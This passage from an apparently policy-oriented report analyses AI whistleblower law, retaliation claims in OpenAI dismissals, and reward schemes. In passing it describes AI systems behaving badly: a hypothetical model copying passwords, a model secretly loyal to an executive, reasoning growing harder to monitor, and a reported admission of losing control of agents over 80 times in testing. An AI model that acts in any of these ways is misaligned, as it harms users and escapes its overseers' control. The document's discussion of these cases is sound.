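One objection is that the thresholds are vague, because a company cannot know in advance which complaints a court would consider "substantial and specific". Courts have long experience with these words, but mostly in cases about government agencies, and a company cannot learn from those cases how to judge a model's hidden abilities. The objection is stronger against the phrase "appropriately respond". Deleting it, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would make the law clearer, but the phrase discourages employees from taking a danger to Congress while the company is competently fixing it. Congress could keep the condition for outside reports and drop it for internal ones, which would also solve the problem of the engineer's first warning.

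As with SB 53, some employees might file reports to avoid dismissal for poor work. Because S. 1792 defines AI broadly, this risk extends to banks, hospitals and shops that have never trained a model. An employer could defeat a retaliation claim by proving that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, but it would incur legal costs in doing so.

Experience with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act suggests that officials may reject too many claims. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by Grassley and another senator that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company. Congress amended the act in 2010 to cover subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covered employees of a listed company's contractors. Some early plaintiffs presumably had weak cases, but a law's definition of an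 employer can greatly affect who is protected.

Employees might disclose secrets such as model weights or instructions for making a weapon. S. 1792 limits this risk by protecting only "lawful" disclosures, and only those made to officials or people inside the company. It would not protect an employee who posted them online. Some risk remains because any of the 535 members of Congress may receive a report, and the Constitution protects members from being sued for what they reveal in a speech to Congress. A secure reporting office in Congress would reduce this risk more than removing members from the list of permitted recipients, which would leave employees dependent on the administration.

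**Displacement of state law.** S. 1792 does not override any state law, so employees could use whichever protection was stronger. They could lose state protections if it were combined with a bill that does override state law. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act list SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the new Illinois act among the laws it would displace. The Great American AI Act could displace more, which is the main reason Bullock thinks it would do more harm than good as written. Both proposals make exceptions for general laws, so California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 should remain in force.

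The fate of SB 53's whistleblower sections is less clear. If a court struck them down along with the rest of the law, safety staff in California would lose their protection for reporting catastrophic risks that break no law. Under Bullock's reading of the Great American AI Act, they would gain a federal right to report illegal conduct, which they already have under state law. Supporters of overriding state laws can reasonably argue that one set of federal rules is easier to follow than several state ones. That is a good argument for uniform incident reports, but it does not justify reducing employees' protection.

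### Gaps that remain

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch support S. 1792 but want Congress to strengthen it first. All three are advocates as well as researchers. Koch founded and runs AIWI. Sayidali and Ganz are affiliated with the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, and Ganz also heads AI policy at Pour Demain. Their proposals still deserve attention because anyone can check most of them against the text of the bill.

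One objection to the bill is that it would stop a company from using a non-disclosure agreement to punish a protected report, but would not punish the company for writing an agreement that frightens people into silence. The proposed remedy is a ban on such agreements modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, the basis of the 2024 complaint against OpenAI. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which led to an $18 million penalty. Companies still write such agreements, so a ban would help only if an agency enforced it.

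**Unpaid testers** would also get no protection, because S. 1792 defines an employer as someone who pays. OpenAI did not pay METR for its investigation. If the company had shut out one of the investigators for alerting a regulator, that person would have had no claim under the bill. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This would include METR's investigators but exclude strangers who test a model uninvited, a limit that companies can reasonably expect.

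The bill does not mention equity either. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether a court would treat the loss of an employee's shares as retaliation, and they propose adding one sentence to the statute to settle the question. For people who receive about half their pay in shares, this may be the most valuable of the proposed changes.

The longer set of amendments by Gitau and colleagues also addresses a problem that only federal law can solve. Many AI researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so losing their job can mean leaving the country. The amendments would let a whistleblower whose visa is at risk stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while the complaint is pending. They require documents showing both the disclosure and the employer's response to it, which addresses a possible concern among employers that people would file complaints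 to extend their stay.

They would also fine companies up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each act of retaliation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. Their most contentious proposal would protect employees who go public when official channels have failed, the danger is imminent, or reporting through those channels would be futile. European law already has a similar rule. Adding such protection to S. 1792 could lose the bill votes in Congress, because the best answer to companies' worries about secrets is that the bill does not protect public disclosure.

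## Judging whether a dismissal was retaliation

Employers almost never say that they dismissed someone for making a report. They cite a leak, a poor review or a colleague's complaint, and sometimes that is the real reason. Three such disputes at OpenAI have become public since 2024, and no court is known to have ruled on any of them.

### What the employee has to prove

A retaliation claim normally has four elements:

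1. The employee made a protected disclosure.
2. The employer knew about it or suspected it. If the manager who ordered the dismissal had never heard of the report, the employee has to show that someone who had heard of it influenced the decision.
3. The employer imposed a penalty, such as dismissal.
4. The disclosure helped to cause the penalty.

The fourth element is usually the hardest to prove. Under the strictest rule, employees must prove that they would have kept their jobs if they had said nothing, although the employer holds most of the evidence. The contributing-factor test is easier to meet. An employee need only show that the report played some part in the penalty, and the employer must then prove that it would have imposed the penalty anyway. Sarbanes-Oxley, SB 53 and California's section 1102.5 use this test, and S. 1792 would too.

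### The contributing-factor test

Suppose the engineer whose model copied passwords makes a report that SB 53 protects. Three weeks later the company dismisses the engineer for emailing test logs to a personal account, which the engineer had in fact done.

The engineer must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The report does not have to be the main reason, and the company's stated reason does not have to be false. A short gap between the report and the dismissal would help show the link, as would an angry message from a manager.

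The burden of proof then moves to the company. SB 53, reproduced on FindLaw, requires "clear and convincing evidence" that the company would have dismissed the engineer for "legitimate, independent reasons" even without the report. The standard means a high probability, though courts do not put a number on it. If jurors thought there was a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed anyone who emailed logs home, the company would win under the ordinary civil standard but should lose under SB 53.

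The company must prove that it would have dismissed the engineer even without the whistleblowing, not just that its rules allowed the dismissal. It would struggle to prove this if two colleagues had emailed similar logs home and received only warnings.

The US Supreme Court clarified the federal version of the test in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that people on the trading desk were pressing him to slant it, and UBS dismissed him soon afterwards. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent".

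The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement, so an employee who relies on Sarbanes-Oxley need not show that the employer felt any hostility. The court said it would still be illegal for an employer to dismiss a whistleblower in the belief that he would be happier in a different job. By the same reasoning, an AI company could break the law by dismissing a researcher because managers no longer trusted them after a protected report, even if the managers regretted the dismissal.

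The employee's report must actually have contributed to the dismissal. In 2025 the appeals court ordered a new trial for Murray because it considered the jury instructions too loose. The judge had told jurors to look for anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him.

*Murray* does not bind California courts when they apply state law. But the California Supreme Court had already taken a similar approach to section 1102.5 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), when it held that whistleblowers do not have to prove the employer's stated reason was a pretext.

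The test is harder for a dismissed employee in Britain, where the disclosure must be the only or main reason for the dismissal. The EU directive's test is easier for whistleblowers to meet than either American version. Once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify its actions.

Gathering evidence can weaken a retaliation claim, and the problem is probably worst for someone who suspects an insider power grab. A data engineer who finds signs of a secret loyalty may want to copy the training examples before anyone deletes them. But copying them may break the company's rules on sensitive information and give the chief executive a defensible reason to dismiss the engineer. Even if a court temporarily blocks the dismissal, SB 53 lets the company discipline the engineer for conduct unrelated to the retaliation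 claim, so the two sides would argue over whether the copying was related.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner, April 2024

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cites a report in The Information that the dismissals followed an internal power struggle, and that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to remove Sam Altman five months earlier. According to Silicon UK, the dismissals came after an internal investigation, but it was not clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

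Two months later, Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview, which the blogger thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and research secrets better against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident he shared the memo with the board, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. He described the alleged leak as a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company told him that the memo was the reason he was being dismissed rather than just warned.

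OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

If someone at OpenAI did make that remark about the memo, it would be strong evidence that the memo was a contributing factor. Aschenbrenner might still have had no claim, because the memo was probably not a protected disclosure. Poor security is not necessarily illegal, OpenAI was not publicly traded, and SB 53 did not yet exist. S. 1792 might protect a similar memo in the future.

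His alliance with Sutskever suggests another possible motive. Dismissing someone for taking the losing side in a boardroom dispute may be unfair, but whistleblower law does not forbid it unless the person also made a protected disclosure.

### The "adult mode" dispute, January 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed its vice president for product policy, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT discuss sexual material with adults. The Wall Street Journal, which reported the dismissal in February, said she doubted that the company could keep such material away from teenagers. OpenAI said it dismissed her because she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

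Aschenbrenner's alleged offence was a disclosure, whereas the discrimination complaint against the executive has no obvious connection with her objections to the product. The most useful evidence would therefore be the history of the complaint, including when the colleague made it, who investigated it, and whether managers were already discussing her removal. Employers have to take such complaints seriously and can't drop one because the accused person has also criticised a product.

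She would also need to have made a protected disclosure. Telling a superior that the product's launch would break a child-protection law could qualify under section 1102.5, but arguing that the product is a bad idea does not. SB 53 would almost certainly not help her, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not include this kind of harm.

### Korbak, Wang and Balesni, autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. The company's first explanation was that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

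In the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they followed the working norms of the time. They argue that if conduct that was normal last month is now a reason for sudden dismissal, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed. They gave their individual accounts in posts on X.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say they were given | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
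| Tomek Korbak | Studied why newer models' reasoning had become harder to monitor; technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | The way he communicated with METR; given verbally, with no details | Talking to METR was his job |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-led the programme that builds safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Opening an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |
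| Mikita Balesni | Tested models for misalignment; worked on the Hugging Face investigation and on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked secrets | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and removed sensitive details from what he sent |

No one disputes Wang's access to the inbox. According to Koch, Wang says she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

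In a statement quoted by ABC News, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators, and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

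The company has not said publicly what information it believes they mishandled. It has good reasons not to, since describing leaked material can spread it further and accusing named people of misconduct can lead to a defamation suit. But it could still give the three a written explanation in private, which Korbak says he did not get.

More details emerged later in October. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, the group that helped METR with its investigation (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. All three deny giving confidential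 information to anyone outside the company.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence for or against a leak. People who work on security use them out of habit, and someone who wanted to hide a leak would use them too. If the chats were innocent, automatic deletion may have destroyed the messages that would prove it.

### Why talking to an evaluator may not be protected

SB 53 might not protect the researchers even if their account is accurate. Their jobs probably make them covered employees, but the law does not list METR or Redwood Research as recipients. OpenAI's invitation did not give METR authority over Korbak or make its staff OpenAI employees, so METR's investigators do not count as his superiors or colleagues.

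Korbak's point that talking to METR was his job is a good answer to the charge of misconduct if the conversations stayed within what OpenAI had authorised, but it does not make them protected disclosures. Section 1102.5 has much the same gap, because a private evaluator is neither a government agency nor an employee's superior.

The researchers could try to base a claim on other grounds, such as reports they made inside the company. If Korbak had told a superior that the loss of monitorability created a catastrophic risk, or that OpenAI had misdescribed it to the public, SB 53 might protect that report. He would then have to show that the report contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI could cite his contacts with METR as an independent reason for dismissing him.

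Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to retaliate because it believes someone may disclose a violation of law to the government. None of the published accounts describes the three researchers going to an authority, but this provision could matter if internal messages showed that managers feared the researchers would talk to state investigators. SB 53's own ban on retaliation has no such wording.

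OpenAI's public promises don't give dismissed employees legal protection. On 12 September Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. About two weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that commits companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came two days after that, and Koch sees them as a betrayal of both promises. President Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but a dismissed employee can't enforce a moral obligation in court.

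One argument for leaving evaluators off the list is that a company could hardly enforce the agreements that limit what evaluators may see if its staff could lawfully ignore those limits. The company might then invite fewer evaluators. A narrower rule could protect staff who answer an evaluator's questions truthfully within the agreed scope, so that a company could not punish them for being candid in an investigation it had requested.

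### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A court would look for records made before the dispute became public, because both sides have since had reason to tidy up their accounts.

| Evidence | Would support the researchers | Would support OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Managers discussed removing them before anyone had found a breach | The company began a leak inquiry without knowing whom it would implicate |
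| Comparable breaches | Colleagues who contacted evaluators in the same way, or kept access they no longer needed, received only a reminder | The company had dismissed people who had raised no concerns for similar breaches |
| Written reasons | The reasons changed, or nobody wrote them down until after the dismissals | A report from before the dismissals names the rule, the information and the recipient |
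| Access logs | Wang asked for her access to be removed, opened one email and reported it at once | She opened emails repeatedly, or a researcher sent files that the evaluators had no permission to see |

The known timing fits both explanations. METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in in late August, and the dismissals came about a month later, which could suggest that the researchers were punished for helping METR. But on 1 September The Information published an article about concerns over the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. The researchers deny being its source. A company that started looking for the source that day might well take a month to finish, and might find unrelated breaches along the way.

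The three different reasons for dismissal are just as ambiguous. A genuine leak inquiry could find one person's messages and another's use of an inbox, but so could a manager who wanted to get rid of three people and searched their records for grounds. Knowing the order of events inside the company would help distinguish the two, as would knowing whether investigators examined everyone who had worked with METR or only these three, which would help most.

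OpenAI could point out that 394 of its employees signed a petition for slower AI development and that it is not known to have dismissed anyone for signing. This is evidence against a general purge of critics, but it is weaker evidence against retaliation in the case of these three, because their work had given them unusually detailed knowledge of the company's failures and regular contact with outsiders.

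Some critics see a pattern in the disputes since 2024. A court might allow evidence of how OpenAI treated other whistleblowers, particularly if the same managers made the decisions. Outsiders have more reason to be careful about inferring a pattern, because the press is much more likely to report a dismissal when the person had challenged the company. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people with no history of raising concerns it has dismissed for mishandling information, or how many critics have kept their jobs after similar breaches.

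### What outsiders cannot know

In a letter of 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked for some of the missing facts: what the researchers shared and with whom, why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal, and whether the company has dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November. No public reply is known, and the company did not have to give one.

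The letter also cites New York Times reporting that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives reportedly answered that slower testing would have put the release schedule at risk. If either employee was among the three, a court could consider an internal warning much clearer than anything in their public letter.

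California's lawsuit against OpenAI may reveal some internal records. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the case rests on unfair-competition and nuisance law, so the court doesn't have to decide why the company dismissed anyone.

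Outsiders have not yet seen the full rules that OpenAI says the researchers broke, the messages they sent, or the investigators' findings. Outsiders also do not know who made the decision or what that person had heard about the researchers' concerns, and the researchers may not know either. A lawsuit would let the researchers demand the records, but if it ended in a settlement or private arbitration, the public might never see those records.

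## Remedies and payments that make reporting more likely

Employees deciding whether to report a danger have to guess what they will lose and how much of that loss will be compensated. Researchers have studied how people respond to such risks and payments in accounting, government contracting and workplace safety, but no comparable study of AI employees is known. The evidence from those fields suggests that people report more when losing a job would hurt them less or when they can expect payment. The right to complain of retaliation afterwards has helped few of the people who report.

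### How rarely claims succeed

When Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002, many scholars and advocates thought it was among the strongest whistleblower laws anywhere. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined every decision from the law's first three years, more than 700 of them. OSHA, which investigates complaints first, found for the employee in 13 of the 361 cases it decided (3.6%). Employees won 6 of 93 appeals to the Labor Department's judges (6.5%).

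Most cases failed on a legal requirement before anyone decided why the employer acted. A third of the employees who lost before the judges had missed the 90-day deadline for complaining. Others worked for a private subsidiary or contractor, or had reported general fraud when the judges required securities fraud. When OSHA examined the employer's reasons, employees won 10.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% when the judges did. Moberly concluded that OSHA was misapplying the contributing-factor test, but employees won only six cases in total before the judges, so the judges can have examined the employer's reasons in no more than about ten.

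Employers' lawyers had a simpler explanation, that the complaints were weak. The Center for Public Integrity (2010) reported this view when the department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066. Moberly's data cannot rule this out, because he had only the officials' own written accounts of each case. He also could not see disputes that ended before anyone filed a complaint, and companies may settle early when they expect to lose. But a complaint that missed a deadline was not necessarily weak.

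Congress has since doubled the deadline to 180 days and extended the act to subsidiaries. OSHA still rarely upholds a claim. The table adds up OSHA's annual figures for fiscal years 2018 to 2023. It includes the airline workers' law because S. 1792 uses that law's procedure.

| Outcome | Sarbanes-Oxley | Airline workers' law |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 9 (1%) | 13 (3%) |
| Settled | 156 (19%) | 81 (17%) |
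| Dismissed | 466 (58%) | 330 (68%) |
| Moved to federal court by the employee | 89 (11%) | 0 |
| Withdrawn | 83 (10%) | 60 (12%) |
| Total | 803 | 484 |

In 2023, OSHA upheld 2 of 114 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, and another 17 were settled. About one complainant in six therefore got something at this stage, but the figures don't show how much, and a settlement might be worth a few weeks' pay or two years' pay.

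S. 1792 would bring back the 90-day deadline that caused many early complaints to fail. It would also rely on the Department of Labor, where OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2026, although the average age of pending cases also fell, to 151 days in fiscal 2025. For 2027, OSHA has requested only 76 staff and proposed moving every case outside workplace safety to a new Office of Civil Rights. If Congress agrees, AI whistleblowers might have to take their complaints to an office that has never handled them.

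### When losing a job costs less

Researchers can use sharp increases in unemployment benefits to measure how much the fear of dismissal keeps people quiet, because the increases reduce the income people lose when they are fired without changing whistleblower laws. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used such increases to study safety complaints at individual workplaces. After benefits rose, employees filed more complaints with the regulator, which also found more violations and imposed more penalties.

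The effect was concentrated in companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely. This fits the idea that fear had kept employees from reporting. A working-paper version, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. The paper also ruled out higher benefits having caused more misconduct.

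The 36.9% figure is an extrapolation, since benefits replace only part of a worker's pay and no real law prevents every dismissal. The complaints were about hazards that an inspector can see on a visit. Unemployment benefits would also make little difference to an AI researcher with millions in shares. The effect should run in the same direction at AI companies, but protection would have to cover equity to have the same relative value.

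### What payments change

Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the government and keep a share of the money recovered. The government then decides whether to join the case. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studies what happened after appeals-court rulings raised the rewards whistleblowers could expect. People filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated them for longer and joined a larger percentage of them.

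This is good evidence that money leads people who know about fraud to report it, and it fits the earlier finding that employees reveal a much larger share of fraud in health care, where such rewards are common. It can't show whether money would lead someone to report a danger that has cost the government nothing.

Payments might also deter misconduct before anyone reports it. Berger and Lee explain that this is hard to test because the Dodd-Frank Act's award programme applied to all listed American companies at almost the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group. They used state laws to get around this. Some states already paid people who exposed accounting fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested, so Dodd-Frank should have changed less for those companies than for the rest.

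*Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compared companies that had faced the state laws with companies that had not, before and after the programme began in 2011. It used the F-score, an estimate of how likely a company is to be misstating its accounts. According to Chicago Booth, the score fell further, by up to 22%, in companies that had not faced the state laws.

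An F-score is a prediction of fraud based on published accounts, so a lower score may mean less fraud or only tidier accounts. Dodd-Frank introduced payments and new protection against retaliation together, and the study cannot fully separate their effects. Berger and Lee suggest that worried managers tighten their controls to find fraud before a whistleblower does. A similar worry might lead an AI company to read its old test logs sooner if someone could be paid for revealing their contents.

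### How the SEC's award programme works

The whistleblower must volunteer original information before the SEC asks about the matter. If the information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million, the whistleblower can apply for an award of 10% to 30% of the money collected. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), significant information, help with the investigation and use of the company's internal channel can raise the percentage, while taking part in the misconduct or waiting too long to report it can lower it. When the largest possible award is unlikely to exceed $5 million, an applicant with no factors against them normally gets the full 30%.

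If the SEC orders a company to pay $20 million but collects only $8 million, the whistleblower's award is between $800,000 and $2.4 million. In one 2025 case, the whistleblower had identified key witnesses and saved investigators a lot of time but received nothing because the agency had not collected any money.

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Awards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
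| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The 2026 figures come from Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, and the earlier ones from Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. The awards are more uneven than the averages show. By 10 August, three people had received nearly 90% of the money awarded so far that fiscal year, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each. Future awards depend on how much the agency collects. In the 2026 fiscal year, it obtained orders for $1.095 billion across all its cases (SEC, 2026).

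An employee who reports to the SEC is unlikely to receive an award. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. Excluding those tips, there were about 300 for every award. This ratio is only a rough guide to the odds, because most awards relate to tips from earlier years.

### Why a share of penalties fits AI safety poorly

If an award is a share of the penalty, reporting a danger that breaks no law earns nothing. The engineer whose model copied passwords might prevent a disaster and still get no award, because the company was legally free to release the model. Timing makes this worse, because the most valuable report about an AI model is made before the model has harmed anyone, whereas a fraud usually leaves money to recover.

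Even when a company has broken an AI law, a share of the fine may be too small to encourage reporting. California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million for breaking its transparency rules, so a 30% share would be $300,000. That fine would not qualify for an award under the SEC's threshold, which requires penalties of more than $1 million. New York's RAISE Act allows a fine of $3 million for a repeated violation, and 30% of that is $900,000.

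Existing whistleblower awards may fit one kind of insider power grab better than most hidden safety failures. If a chief executive sells a federal department a model that is secretly loyal to the executive, the company may have defrauded the government, and an employee who exposes the fraud could receive an award under the False Claims Act. Selling an honestly described unsafe model would not qualify. But the government can ask a court to dismiss a False Claims Act case, which is a serious weakness if the executive has friends in the administration.

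### A researcher with $2 million in equity

Suppose a researcher earns a salary of $250,000 and would lose $2 million in equity if dismissed. The researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that reporting a danger will lead to dismissal and then a year without work. Let d be the chance of dismissal, S the lost salary and E the lost equity. The expected loss from speaking is

d × (S + E) = 0.5 × ($250,000 + $2,000,000) = $1,125,000.

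If w is the chance that a dismissed employee recovers everything the law allows, and R is the amount it allows, the expected recovery is d × w × R. R is zero with no protection, $250,000 with back pay and $500,000 with double back pay, which S. 1792 would provide. If the law also replaced the lost equity, R would be $2.5 million. The table shows the expected loss minus the expected recovery. All the inputs are invented.

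| Remedy | w = 20% | w = 60% | w = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $1,125,000 | $1,125,000 | $1,125,000 |
| Back pay | $1,100,000 | $1,050,000 | $1,012,500 |
| Double back pay | $1,075,000 | $975,000 | $900,000 |
| Double back pay and lost equity | $875,000 | $375,000 | $0 |

A 20% chance of recovery is close to the share of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints that OSHA upholds or the parties settle. This estimate is probably generous, since a settlement may pay much less than the full amount. At 20%, doubling back pay is worth only $25,000 to the researcher. Even certain victory would leave an expected loss of $875,000 if the remedy excluded the equity.

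Once the law covers equity, the researcher's expected loss depends mainly on the chance of recovery. Raising that chance from 20% to 60% reduces the loss by $500,000. A legislature that added equity to the statute but left the short deadlines and the shortage of investigators in place would achieve less than half of the possible benefit.

Reducing the chance of dismissal from 50% to 25% would lower a whistleblower's expected loss by $562,500, even with no remedy. That is more than double the reduction from full equity compensation when only one claim in five succeeds. Anonymous channels and court orders that keep people in their jobs may therefore be worth more than generous damages.

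The loss could also be smaller or larger than $2 million. A researcher loses little if a competitor hires them with a similar grant of shares, but may lose more if the whole industry avoids them. Employees of a listed company can normally sell vested shares before they speak, so the company has less to threaten them with. But someone who sells while knowing about an undisclosed danger risks an accusation of insider trading.

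### Other ways to cover the loss

An award programme could in theory make up the $875,000 that remains when w is 20% and the law covers equity. If the researcher had a 5% chance of an award, the award would have to be $17.5 million. If the award were 30% of the money collected, the government would need to collect more than $58 million, about 5% of everything the SEC obtained in orders in the 2026 fiscal year.

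**A fixed fund** could pay a set amount for a report that experts confirm, whether or not the company broke a law. A $1 million payment with a 50% chance of confirmation is worth $500,000 on average to the researcher, as much as raising the chance of recovery from 20% to 60%. Virginia already has a standing fund for a different purpose, the Fraud and Abuse Whistle Blower Reward Fund, which is covered in the state's *Annual Whistle Blower Report*.

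Deciding who qualifies for an award would be difficult. An SEC award follows a successful enforcement case, but a danger that breaks no law would not lead to one, so a panel would have to decide whether the danger was real and whether the company had been hiding it. The panel would need access to the model, which the company might refuse. It would also need protection from political pressure, or it might reject a report against an ally of the government. A fee on the largest AI developers could pay for the fund, though companies would reasonably object to paying for reports about a competitor.

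**Legal-defence funds** pay for a lawyer whether or not the whistleblower eventually wins. In the earlier example of a former employee considering an article, a fund could cover the $30,000 expected cost that remained even when the non-disparagement clause was certain to fail in court, but it could not replace $2 million in shares for many people. It could also make it pointless for a company to prolong a case until the whistleblower runs out of money. The fund's managers would have to choose which cases to support before knowing who is right, and if they depended on a rival company's donations, the accused company would have an easy way to discredit the whistleblowers they supported.

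**Compensation for lost equity** would address the largest loss, but a court would have to decide what the equity was worth. Shares in a private company have no daily market price, and a disclosure may itself reduce their value. A good rule would use the value just before the report became public. Otherwise a company could pay less because the whistleblower had revealed something serious.

Companies could protect employees' equity by contract, without waiting for Congress. Shares would keep vesting while a retaliation claim is pending, and an independent arbitrator would decide at the end who keeps them. For someone with as much equity at stake as Daniel Kokotajlo had, this term would be worth far more than double back pay. An employee facing dismissal for poor work might file a claim just to keep vesting, but having to return the shares if the claim proved unfounded would discourage that.

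### Whether payments attract bad reports

Evidence from lawsuits counts against the objection that people will invent or exaggerate dangers for money. Dey and colleagues found that the government joined a larger percentage of cases when rewards were higher. It should have joined a smaller percentage if higher rewards had mainly attracted worthless cases. The effort that a lawsuit requires may partly explain this result. A whistleblower who sues usually has to persuade a lawyer that the case is worth bringing, whereas anyone can fill in an online form.

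The unemployment study, which did not involve rewards, also found more violations and penalties after complaints increased. The higher totals don't prove that each extra complaint was as good as the earlier ones, but they make it unlikely that most of the extra complaints were groundless.

Regulators do receive bad reports. Two people sent the SEC more than 14,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and about 12,000 in the 2025 fiscal year. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in 2025. An AI regulator with few technical staff would find it much harder than the SEC to sort through thousands of reports, especially now that a chatbot can write a convincing one in seconds. It could ask for a log, a test result or other evidence before assigning an expert.

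Paying whistleblowers a share of penalties can also reward waiting, because a larger fraud may lead to a larger award. The SEC cut eight awards in 2025 for unreasonable delay in reporting. Waiting would be far more dangerous if an AI model were stealing passwords. A fixed payment gives people less reason to wait, and it could shrink for each week someone waits to report a known danger.

The prospect of a large reward can make a true report less credible when no one else can check the evidence. A log of stolen passwords is equally convincing whether or not the engineer who reports it hopes for money, because others can check it. But the evidence of a power grab may be an employee's account of what the chief executive said in a private meeting, and a board or jury would have good reason to discount that account if the employee stood to gain $5 million. Compensation for proven losses carries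 less of this risk because it leaves the employee roughly where they would have been if they had kept quiet.

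## Taking a report outside the company

Any legal protection or payment for a whistleblower usually depends on who receives the report. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that protection should cover the warning itself, however it is reported. American law does not yet work that way, so an employee whose internal report has failed, or would be unsafe to make, has to plan an outside report carefully. The steps below are general information, not legal advice, and a lawyer might well change their order in a particular case.

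### Steps for an employee

1. Take independent legal advice. The company's lawyers act for the company, so the employee needs a separate lawyer and should contact them from a personal device. What a client tells a lawyer to get advice is normally privileged, which means that a court cannot force either of them to reveal it.
2. Identify which law applies. This depends on where the employee works, what they saw and whether the company has government contracts. The shortest deadline for a retaliation complaint is 30 days.
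3. Write down what happened and when. A good record separates what the employee saw from what colleagues said and what the employee inferred. It belongs with the lawyer, not in a company document or a chat with the company's AI model, since the company may be able to read both.
4. Choose a recipient that the law lists and that can act on the report.
5. Disclose the least that makes the point.
6. Preserve evidence lawfully. An employee can usually keep their own contract, pay records and performance reviews. For other company records, it is safer to note the file name, location and date so that an investigator can demand the file. The employee should not delete anything, including personal messages about the matter.

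Nobody needs to finish these steps before calling the police about an immediate threat to life.

The engineer whose model copied passwords has ten days before the release, so he or she may have to complete the first three steps in a weekend. A lawyer in California would check whether the company had broken a legal duty. If the company's published safety framework requires staff to fix such a problem before release, marking it as resolved may breach SB 53. A one-page report to the state attorney general could include the test, its date, the manager's decision and where the logs are stored. It would not need to include the prompts that trigger the behaviour.

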